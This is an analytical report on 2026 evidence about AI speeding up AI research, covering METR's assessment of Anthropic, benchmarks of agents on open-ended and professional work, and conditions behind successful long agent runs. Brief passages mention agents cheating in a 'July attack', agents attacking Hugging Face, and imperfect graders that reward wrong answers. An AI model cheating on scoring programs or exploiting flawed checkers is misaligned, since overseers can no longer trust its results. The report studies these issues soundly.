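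The result depends on how much research the extra code produces. If research output rises with the square root of the amount of code, eight times as much code means 2.8 times as much research. If it rises with the cube root, output only doubles. Kwa also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If agents need twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase is fourfold, and the square-root estimate falls to two.

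Surveys have a different weakness, because people may not know how productive they would have been without AI. In a survey published in May by METR (2026), technical workers reported that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and their speed by a median of 3. METR expected the gain in speed to be larger, since faster workers may spend some of the extra time on less valuable tasks. It also gave reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains.

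In its February risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that its models posed little risk of automating research. In its 2026 review of the report, METR found the argument inadequately supported and considered the survey weak evidence.

In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The index tracks the feedback loop more closely than a count of lines of code does, because it covers research as a whole. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and a model might overestimate the contribution of models like itself. A constant error could not explain such a large rise, though changes in the work or in how it was rated could exaggerate it.

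Even an accurate index would not measure how fast research is moving. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, projects would finish 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger because Claude also assists with work that people lead, or smaller because people still have to supervise what Claude leads. The forecaster Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. He assumes that the remaining work is not much harder to hand over than the first 26% was.

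### No doubling in the September evaluations

The system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, estimated that progress was at least 1.5 times as fast as before. METR also evaluated the model and found no sustained doubling of the pace. The two findings are compatible because a 1.5-fold speed-up is substantial but well short of a doubling.

The same month, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback loop was too weak to sustain itself, which in the growth model means that *s* was still below *d*. This could be true even if AI had already made research considerably faster.

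Anthropic had taken a similar public position in its August risk report, acknowledging a considerable speed-up from AI but putting it below a factor of two. METR also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two differed. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company considered it plausible that the true figure was above two, but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

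Describing 1.97 as less than two is accurate but misleading, particularly when the uncertainty is much larger than 0.03. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

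### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published a much more thorough investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and members of its team still disagreed about the evidence.

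METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on training, computing, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mainly for data analysis.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If scores and time horizons are still related as they were in the past, the time horizons of Anthropic's models now double in roughly half the time.

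That interval does not cover all the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways to analyse the data give speed-ups between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understate how good its models were, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

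The first explanation would weaken the case for a doubling. METR separately warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 20% higher than the one METR measured, the speed-up would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. A company that had fallen behind could also grow quickly for a while by catching up, without AI doing more of its research.

METR's time-horizon chart shows no acceleration during 2026, but it is too imprecise to rule one out. In the January fit, starting from 2024 instead of 2023 made growth look almost 1.5 times as fast, so an industry-wide speed-up of 1.4 times might not be visible in the chart.

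### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps about 80%. If total progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would make it roughly 1.7 times as fast. If total progress is 1.3 times as fast, AI alone would make it about 1.2 times as fast.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the amount of computing used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. AI's contribution to research remains a possible explanation, but a better training method can also raise the rate of progress, as training models to reason did in 2024, when AI was doing far less research. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

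Staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, not by completing projects on its own. This fits OpenAI's records, in which agents failed most tasks lasting several hours but succeeded at much of the monitoring and technical support.

Anthropic staff's own estimates were much higher than METR's. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that this was twice the gain staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave the polls very little weight. People had answered them quickly, and a gain for one person need not speed up the company by the same amount. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for computers to run the experiments.

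The gap between 12 and two also shows why AI's usefulness can rise rapidly without research progress rising as fast. METR had expected this to be a serious obstacle. It writes that a marked acceleration would be surprising because returns diminish and progress depends on scaling up computing, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to compensate.

METR nevertheless found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Continued progress also requires less data and computing than continued acceleration. The finding removes some reasons to expect a stall but does not establish that *s* is greater than *d*.

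### Why the estimate rose between September and November

METR's November estimate included models that nobody outside Anthropic could use. The Indian Express lists three. The one METR calls Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

According to thezvi, once these internal models are included, one can no longer argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off step and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. Someone who looked only at public models could still make that argument. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, and that METR's figure was higher because it used data from newer, unreleased models.

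The three successive speed-up estimates of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 all lie within METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so their rise doesn't establish that research was steadily getting faster. Each new analysis covered more models and so gave a better estimate for roughly the same year. The true speed-up may have risen over those weeks or been close to 1.9 all along.

The wording of the findings also exaggerates the change. METR's September judgement of "no sustained doubling" meant that the speed-up had not reached a factor of two and stayed there. Its November estimate of "about twice as fast" was the central value in a range of 1.3 to three, so the true value could well be below two. If the speed-up were 1.8, the September finding would have been correct and the November estimate only slightly too high.

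Cunningham and colleagues addressed a different question. A nearly twofold speed-up can come from a loop that cannot sustain itself, as in the example where the doubling time fell from 22 months to 12 and then stayed there. METR's review found a large effect from AI and no clear bottleneck, which makes their conclusion less certain but does not contradict it.

### How far outsiders can check the finding

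Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR submitted about 100 pages and says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions, state that they depended on redacted material, and include a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

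The public can therefore examine how METR reasoned from the AECI scores, but cannot test the unreleased models that produced several of them. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. It also says that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have reached a different estimate if they had seen the evidence.

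Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, and that the information was commercially sensitive. Both reasons are plausible, and the second does not depend on the first. McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report with Anthropic's analysis.

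The timing gives sceptics another reason for caution. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, two weeks after METR's report, and investors may value a company more highly if its research is accelerating. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay by a developer who works with coding agents, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one.

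That objection is stronger against the delay than against the speed-up. Anthropic is the only source for its training schedule, whereas METR saw the internal data behind its estimate and could have published a lower one. METR depends on AI companies for access, which is a reason to want a second reviewer. But Anthropic's public report in August had made the acceleration look smaller than METR thought it was, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company was simply exaggerating.

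Other companies could make the finding easier to test by publishing how their models' perplexity in pretraining has improved over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. In *AI #196*, thezvi writes that OpenAI published such a record and called on others to do the same. These records would show whether pretraining progress sped up at several companies, but they would miss gains from later training and would not be enough to tell whether AI was the cause.

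### From a faster pace to a shrinking doubling time

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. METR's Ajeya Cotra compared the policy with the findings, which were not from her own investigation, and thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's central estimate supports this claim about the current pace of progress, though the lower part of the estimate's range might not.

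Zvi Mowshowitz goes further, saying that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without people, less than a year away. He was not surprised by the speed-up, but notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial one and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Forecasters who underestimated this speed-up may well underestimate the next one. Still, moving from useful assistance to full automation is a much larger step than moving from a speed-up of 1.3 times to 1.9. McCandlish describes METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Amodei wrote on 30 November that AI could not yet build its own successor, though it might soon.

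If METR is right, forecasts based on Anthropic's pace before October 2025 are too slow. That alone would only require a steeper exponential, as in 2024, but a continuing feedback loop would require a curve whose doubling time keeps shrinking. For example, if the best public models had a horizon of 40 hours in September 2026, a forecast with a constant doubling time of 110 days would diverge from one whose doubling time starts at 110 days and shrinks by 10% after every doubling.

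| Date | Constant doubling time | Shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | About 400 hours | About 570 hours |
| September 2028 | About 4,000 hours | About 52,000 hours |

The difference is well within METR's usual error of a factor of two after one year, but after two years the constant forecast is too low by a factor of 13. A forecaster who waits for clear evidence from public time horizons could therefore lose most of the warning time.

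Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. If Models 2, 3 and 4 were successive generations, they arrived about six weeks apart, so a two-week wait could lengthen the time between generations by about a third. The effect would be smaller if other preparations for the next model continued during the wait. The rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic itself decides what qualifies.

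## Open-ended and professional work where agents still fail

METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast applies to well-specified tasks. Much professional work is less well specified. A researcher, for example, has to decide which ideas deserve a proper test and when the evidence is good enough to publish. Several groups tried agents on open-ended or professional work in 2026, and the agents mostly did badly. Sceptics can fairly cite these results as evidence of what agents cannot yet do, but judging whether progress on such work is slow requires at least two scores from the same test.

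### Two research papers that the experts rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether an agent could carry out a whole research project. They used the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on the same questions and could grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving unfamiliar kinds of data.

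Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, using a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw. Each agent had $3,000 to spend on model use, plus rented GPUs and internet access. The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The only technical obstacle they could not overcome was a bug in OpenClaw. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed collaborators beforehand, and nine of the 11 who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

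The original authors still rejected both papers, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a six-point scale. Both agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to those the authors had first tried, but gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours because of small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tested six statistics of its own design, found nothing useful and concluded that no signal inside the model would work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

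The agents also made poor use of criticism. They sent their drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and in about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the experts later made, but mixed them with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of running the better experiments they needed, although both had more than half of their model budget left at the end. The AI reviewer may not have been a good judge either, since a reviewer that rejected every paper would have produced the same results.

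Unlike the agents in the July attack, these agents did not cheat in any significant way. Kirgis and colleagues found that they dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. This may be partly because the task had no scoring program to exploit.

Two papers are a small sample. If agents had a 30% chance of acceptance each time, which was the collaborators' median forecast, they would fail twice in a row 49% of the time. The scores are more informative than the count, because neither paper came close to acceptance. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. NeurIPS is also a demanding standard. When it had two committees judge the same submissions, about half of the papers accepted by one would have been rejected by the other. But these two papers would not have reached a committee, since both exceeded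 the nine-page limit.

A different harness didn't help much. Kirgis and colleagues gave one of the questions to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, with the same time and budget, and saw nearly all of the same failures.

These results are compatible with METR's findings at Anthropic, where AI mostly sped up research by assisting people. An agent that handles the engineering is valuable to a researcher who chooses the experiments and judges the results. The two rejections are evidence against the stronger forecast that researchers will soon hand over entire projects. How much this matters for the feedback loop depends on how much of AI development is open-ended, which Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know. If most of it consists of improving known metrics, agents could automate a large part of it even if they remain bad at writing conference papers.

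### METR's two tests of judgement

Kinniment and colleagues' METR update, which reported longer time horizons, also included two tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

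METR's staff design evaluations professionally, so they are well placed to judge the first task. But a count of useful designs is a crude measure. If every design fails, the count doesn't show whether the best one needed a small correction or was hopeless, and it could stay at zero through several generations of better models. The count also needs a human comparison, because experienced researchers have many bad ideas too.

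The second task is better for tracking progress because a model's ratings can move gradually closer to those of experts. Anthropic used the same principle to build LMCA, a benchmark of arguments that experts have rated. It combines LMCA with two other tests in a Conceptual Reasoning Index, meant for questions with little evidence and no verifiable answer. Scores on this index for successive models could show whether judgement is improving more slowly than coding or only started from a lower level.

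An earlier METR test compared two models on research. *METR*, a page of notes on the organisation's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine learning project, while Claude Opus 4.6 had found two. METR estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to think of, test and implement the insights Mythos Preview found. But the model was poor at judging which ideas were good, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. Opus 4.8 had much the same faults in the NeurIPS experiment. Models may therefore be improving faster at producing ideas than at choosing between them, though a difference of two insights on one project is weak evidence.

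### Professional tasks with a best score of 12%

In November, the analysis firm SemiAnalysis released a benchmark of professional work on which the best model scored 12%. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) describes the benchmark's 11 fields, which include law, finance, biology, chip design and software engineering. The law and finance tasks were so hard that "basically every model scores exactly 0".

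The scores are low partly by design. Kan and colleagues wanted a test for the strongest models, and they discuss the expertise needed to write tasks that such models solve less than 20% of the time. If that was their goal, a best score of 12% mostly shows that the tasks are as hard as they intended, not that agents fail at 88% of what lawyers, chip designers and biologists do.

The MIT study of office tasks, which found a 60% success rate, instead favored language models by keeping only tasks on which they might save time. Neither figure is an estimate for professional work as a whole. Kan and colleagues also chose fields where they expect AI to earn the most money and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance.

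Safety filters lowered some scores further. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra sometimes block requests in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended). But the filters can't explain most of the shortfall. If all 11 fields count equally, a model that scored 12% overall and got nothing in those three would still average only 16.5% in the other eight. The filters have a larger effect on the rankings. Meta's Muse Wonder Full was the best available model for cybersecurity, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in biology, probably because its filters are weaker.

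Opus 5.5 was the best model overall and came first in quantitative trading, hardware design and chip design, but Astra was clearly ahead on tasks related to AI self-improvement. A company that picked the best model for each field would therefore get better results on average than one that used any single model.

SemiAnalysis sells research on the AI industry, and it built GDPx with 14 specialised data companies. A test that exposes large gaps in agents' professional skills is good publicity for businesses that supply expert data. This is no reason to think the scores are wrong, but independent experts should check whether low scores on the law and finance tasks reflect a lack of skill, because a missing document or an unreasonable marking rule can also produce a zero.

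Agents also struggle with much more ordinary work. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes ShellBench, a test of personal tasks involving emails, calendars, receipts and chats, some of them out of date or fraudulent. Its designers ran each task three times under identical conditions. GPT-6 Astra did best but succeeded all three times on fewer than half of the tasks.

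Three successes in a row is a strict standard, since an agent that succeeded on 79% of independent attempts would meet it only 49% of the time. But people who delegate their bills and appointments need that consistency. Some of the mistakes were serious. In one task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect payments in 40.3% of attempts. In another, they overlooked that somebody had to collect a child from school in 79.5% of attempts. Among attempts that produced broadly the right result, about one in ten still broke a safety requirement.

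The harness also made a large difference on ShellBench. Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in a harness called Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code.

### How failures change as tasks get longer

A success rate doesn't show what went wrong. To find out, Wang, Bai and colleagues (*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, 2026) built HORIZON, a test with more than 700 tasks in four fields: using websites, operating a computer through typed commands, querying databases and controlling a simulated robot. They lengthened tasks by inserting steps that no agent could skip or by joining several tasks together. They defined a task's length as the fewest actions an ideal agent would need, so a simple task doesn't count as long just because a clumsy agent takes 50 actions on it.

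Success usually held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. If the chance of error were constant, the largest drop would come at the start. For example, an agent that gets each part right 90% of the time would have a success rate of 90%, 81% and 73% after one, two and three parts. The late drop suggests that agents are more likely to make errors on later parts than on earlier ones, as language models were when they added up long series of numbers.

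Performance collapsed at different points in different fields. Agents on websites failed after their tasks had been extended only a very few times, and success with the robot fell steeply as soon as tasks got slightly longer. Performance on database and command-line work held up for longer. The number of steps an agent can manage in one field is therefore a poor guide to how many it can manage in another.

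Wang and colleagues sorted the failures into seven kinds. Misread instructions, false assumptions and unnoticed changes in the environment occurred on both short and long tasks. The other four matter most on long tasks.

| Kind of error | Example | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Bad planning | Deleting a backup before the data transfer has finished | Occurs at all lengths, dominant on long tasks |
| Ignoring an earlier instruction | Proposing changes to payment data that the user had put off limits | Rare on short tasks |
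| Running out of memory | Losing figures from earlier pages when the record grows too long | Rare on short tasks |
| Building on an earlier mistake | Reusing a table that still contains deleted entries | Rare on short tasks |

The agents in the NeurIPS experiment made similar mistakes. They abandoned promising plans early and built the rest of the project on that decision. They also broke explicit rules about page length and exploration time. In HORIZON, an agent can ignore an instruction that is still in the model's working record, so a larger memory alone would not prevent this kind of error.

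Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger models alone are unlikely to solve these problems, and recommend better planning, checks during the work and memory that reminds the model of earlier constraints. Their evidence about stronger models is limited, because the performance curves come from GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, and cannot show how much a stronger generation would improve. A language model classified the failures, and it agreed well with a human expert, but this was checked on only 40 of more than 3,100 records.

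### Why a low first score is weak evidence of slow growth

ARC-AGI-3 is a good reason to be cautious about all of these results. The test puts agents into small, unfamiliar games and leaves them to work out the rules. People can solve every game, but the best model scored 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. Less than six months later, the best score on the foundation's standard harness was 62.7%.

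| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 1 to 199 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 1 to 2.3 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 1.7 to 1 |

The score rose 30 points in four months and then another 32 in six weeks, so progress seems to speed up when measured in percentage points. But if the score is treated as a success rate, the odds of success roughly tripled every month in both periods. Steady improvement can therefore barely change scores near zero and then raise them quickly as they approach 50%. A score of zero in law on GDPx may hide improvement in the same way.

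But ARC-AGI-3 is a famous example because its scores rose so fast, and scores on other tests may not rise as quickly. Developers can also train for a well-known benchmark once it is public. The harness matters here too, since Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with one that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's working record. A better harness might raise some of the other low scores as quickly, though changing it did little for the research papers.

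Low scores that persist as new models come out would be much better evidence for the sceptics than a single low score, but most results so far are first measurements. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, the best full-completion rate was 20.6% when the benchmark began in June. Like the 12% on GDPx, that figure alone doesn't show whether performance is growing. The second run in the NeurIPS experiment used another model from the same summer, so it tested whether the failures depended on one model and harness. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

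Where a second measurement exists, agents improved. On METR's machine learning project, the number of insights rose from two to four. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 13% of research tasks lasting four to eight hours in March, about as low as the best GDPx score. Their success rate reached 35% by October, perhaps partly because the mix of tasks changed.

In OpenAI's figures, the odds of success on those research tasks grew 3.6-fold in seven months. If the odds on GDPx grow at that rate, its best score will reach about 29% by May 2027 and 50% in the autumn. At the pace of ARC-AGI-3, it would pass 50% in January. If the best score is still near 12% in May, after several new models have been tested on the same tasks, that would be real evidence that agents are improving more slowly at professional work. The comparison should leave out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, because stricter safety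 filters could hold down scores there even if the models had become more capable.

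## What the successful long runs have in common

The models that scored 12% or less on GDPx are closely related to those that ported Bun and formalised Fermat's Last Theorem. The results differ partly because the tasks were different and people set up the runs differently. The table compares five large runs from 2026. The browser run was the least successful.

| | Browser | C compiler | Bun port | Fermat | Navier–Stokes |
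|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run length | About a week | Two weeks | 11 days | 11 days | 88 hours |
| Agents at peak | About 2,000 | 16 | About 64 | A team of agents | About 10,000 |
| Tokens or cost | Trillions of tokens | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 | 6 billion output tokens | 130 billion output tokens |
| Automatic checker | Code compiler, with small errors allowed | Test suites, with GCC as a reference | Rust compiler and Bun's tests | Lean | Lean, once a written proof existed |
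| Human steering | Instructions before the run | Tests and feedback | Guide and daily supervision | Occasional priorities | Moved agents, passed on ideas, replaced the model |
| Outside verification | A developer compiled and ran it | A compiler expert reviewed the code | Another company uses it | Expert review and a second proof checker | Mathematicians still studying it in October |

The browser's figure of 2,000 agents, higher than the several hundred in Lin's written account, comes from his interview with Willison.

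To varying degrees, these runs had an automatic checker, a task that divides into parts, a written record of the project's state, and a large budget. Each limits how much small errors can accumulate.

### Frequent checks on small pieces

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 1,000 steps without an error only once in about 23,000 attempts. If a perfect checker tests every step, the agent can finish by repeating the few that fail, which adds about 1% more work.

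This works only if the checks are frequent. Suppose a failed check means redoing everything since the last one.

| Steps between checks | Total work, compared with no errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 times |
| 10 | 1.1 times |
| 100 | 2.7 times |
| 1,000 | 23,000 times |

A checker is therefore much more useful when a task divides into small pieces. The Bun port had 1,448 files, and the Fermat proof had 29,511 theorems. Anthropic counts about 533,000 additional supporting lemmas in the proof files. Small pieces also let an agent start each one without a long history of its own mistakes. In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, such a history made language models more error-prone.

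In practice, checkers miss some errors. Carlini warns that a checker must be nearly perfect, or agents will solve the wrong problem. Bun's tests make more than a million checks. After the port, Sumner's team also began feeding automatically generated input to Bun's parsers, which read code and data files. About 100 billion of these trials led to around 15 proposed fixes.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept a bogus proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Anthropic's proof passed an independent checker as well as Lean, so a mistake in it would have had to get past both.

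Even with a sound proof checker, a person still has to decide whether the formal theorem matches the original statement, according to *AIProver* (2026), a paper on translating mathematics into Lean. That decision was easy for Fermat's one-line statement but much harder for Navier–Stokes.

The browser project tolerated errors and relied on agents to fix them. Lin reports that the error rate stayed small and steady. In a later run, the agents badly broke the code by reorganising the whole browser, then got it working again within a few days. This approach can work for software if agents fix errors as fast as they make them, whereas a single false step invalidates a mathematical proof.

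### Written records and money for retries

Long projects take many sessions, and each new session has only what earlier ones wrote down. Carlini's agents kept progress files and lists of failed approaches, so later sessions didn't have to retry them. The early Fermat attempts lacked such a record, and *Prove2Me* (2026), from DAPLab, the Columbia University group behind the platform, adds that agents duplicated work. Those failures are better evidence for the value of a record than the successful run alone, because checking proofs in Lean evidently wasn't enough.

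Records can also spread mistakes. Lin therefore encouraged agents to rewrite their working notes often instead of adding to them. In the Bun port, two agents reviewed each entry in the document on memory use before other agents relied on it.

A large budget pays for retries, reviewers and rereading. In the Bun port, three of the four agents assigned to each file reviewed or corrected the first one's work, and about 92% of the input tokens were text the model had already processed. But a large budget isn't enough without the other conditions. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment had more than half of their model budget left when they submitted papers that the experts rejected. They had no reliable way to tell which further experiments would improve the papers.

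People wrote little of the code or mathematics in these runs, but they did much of the work of setting up the right conditions for the agents. Lattner drew a similar lesson when he reviewed the C compiler. In Willison's summary of that review, AI automates implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important.

The four conditions do not guarantee success. Companies choose which runs to publish, and some unpublished runs may have met all four and still failed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a scoring program, a shared message board and a lot of compute, but many of their tasks were probably impossible, so better coordination only helped them continue in the wrong direction.

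### Why training favours checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, needs a huge number of scores. If a company trains a model on 10,000 problems with 16 attempts at each, it has 160,000 attempts to score. A program can score them all cheaply, but one expert spending an hour on each would need 80 working years.

The scores also have to be accurate, especially on hard problems. Suppose a model solves 5% of a set of problems, and the grader accepts every correct answer and one in ten wrong ones. About two-thirds of the rewarded answers will be wrong, so training will partly teach the model to make mistakes that the grader accepts.

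Formal mathematics largely avoids both problems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes it as a reinforcement learning environment in which a model searches for a chain of correct statements leading to the theorem, with Lean as an "incorruptible referee". Google DeepMind built AlphaProof around Lean from the start. The bug that Trail of Bits found shows that "incorruptible" is too strong, but Lean is still far more reliable than a tired expert or another language model.

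When a task is checkable, the program that checks the work can help train the model and later catch its mistakes during a long run. This fits Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up on measures dominated by programming and mathematics. But progress on checkable tasks is also easier to measure, so researchers may be missing some improvement elsewhere. A controlled test would train one copy of a model on checkable work and another on uncheckable work, using equal computing power, then compare their gains on new tasks of both kinds.

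### Four agents finish Minecraft

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes an October 2026 run at Google DeepMind that had no test suite or proof checker. Four agents shared one goal, to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. They wrote short JavaScript programs that Mineflayer, an open-source library, ran in the game. The agents did not see the screen, but each program returned text, such as a player's position and inventory or an error message.

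The agents won after running 2,783 programs over 27 hours and 14 minutes. About 22% of the programs ended in an error, and the players died 605 times, or once every 2.7 minutes. Winning took 13 steps that depended on one another, from gathering the first resources to killing the dragon.

The agents could check much of their work in the game itself. The median program ran for 34 seconds, so an agent could quickly find out whether it had obtained the iron it wanted or lost its tools. The agents kept shared notes and divided the work themselves, with one collecting food while another looked for diamonds. Nineteen minutes into the run, one agent warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting function. All four later used a helper with the fix, which appeared in 655 of their programs.

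Quick feedback did not always reveal why a plan had failed. The agents opened the portal to the dragon's island after 13 hours. Only around the 21st hour did they work out that crystals on tall pillars kept healing the dragon and that they could reach the crystals by stacking dirt. They needed another six hours to destroy the crystals and win. Gemini had learned a great deal about Minecraft in training, so a lack of information about the game does not fully explain the delay.

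The budget was small, with the tokens used up to the win costing about $520 at Google's introductory price or $1,040 at the standard price. The whole session cost $1,620 at the standard price, including a fifth agent that only observed and a day of play after the win. The agents could recover from 605 deaths because a dead player returned to the same world and teammates could often retrieve what it had dropped. If each death had instead caused $1,000 of damage to a company's database, the total would have been $605,000. A long run therefore needs a budget that covers its likely failures, which may not be large in dollars.

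This was a single run on Easy difficulty, so it gives no success rate. Mineflayer also revealed things that human players cannot see, including blocks behind solid rock and the dragon's internal state.

A run's length is a poor measure of an agent's ability. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* reports that a system relying mostly on one Claude Opus 5 agent beat the game on Normal difficulty in about three hours. That agent had 37 ready-made Minecraft tools, which probably explains much of the difference between its time and the 27-hour run. A better harness can make a run much shorter, and a 27-hour run may be long partly because the agents kept failing.

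### Better models or bigger budgets

Bill Chen, an engineer at OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that the length of a task a system can complete autonomously is a "very good indicator of how intelligent and how general" that system is. His claim is less convincing if companies can get longer tasks done by spending more on the same model.

The table gives the output tokens for several runs and prices them all at $50 per million, the rate for Claude Fable 5.1. Actual prices differ between models, so the price column mainly compares how much text the agents generated. The table also includes a much smaller mathematical project, in which an unreleased version of Claude found a new lower bound related to the Riemann zeta function. Anthropic reports that this took two sessions.

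| Run | Output tokens | Cost at $50 per million | Reported total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft, up to the win | 16 million | $800 | $520 to $1,040 |
| Riemann zeta bound | 31 million | $1,550 | None |
| C compiler | 140 million | $7,000 | Just under $20,000 |
| Bun port | 690 million | $34,500 | About $165,000 |
| Fermat | 6 billion | $300,000 | None |
| Navier–Stokes | 130 billion | $6.5 million | "Millions of dollars" |

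Output made up about a fifth of the cost of the Bun port, and input made up the rest. With the same proportions, the Fermat run would have cost about $1.4 million and the Navier–Stokes run about $31 million. The $31 million figure is hard to reconcile with executives' talk of "millions", so either the agents reread less than in the Bun port or OpenAI valued its own computing well below public prices.

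Bigger budgets explain part of the progress. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) reports that the Fermat run used orders of magnitude more computing power than three other formalisation projects. Spending also rose with each headline result, from the compiler to Bun to Fermat to Navier–Stokes. The browser is an exception, since it came first and may have cost around $4 million.

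Better models matter too. The new Riemann zeta bound took less than 1/4,000 as much output as the Navier–Stokes run. During the browser project, Lin found that Claude Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts, while GPT-5.2 was much better at staying on task. A larger budget is of limited use if the model stops before using it. Carlini's compiler improved from one Claude model to the next, although he doesn't say whether each had the same harness and budget.

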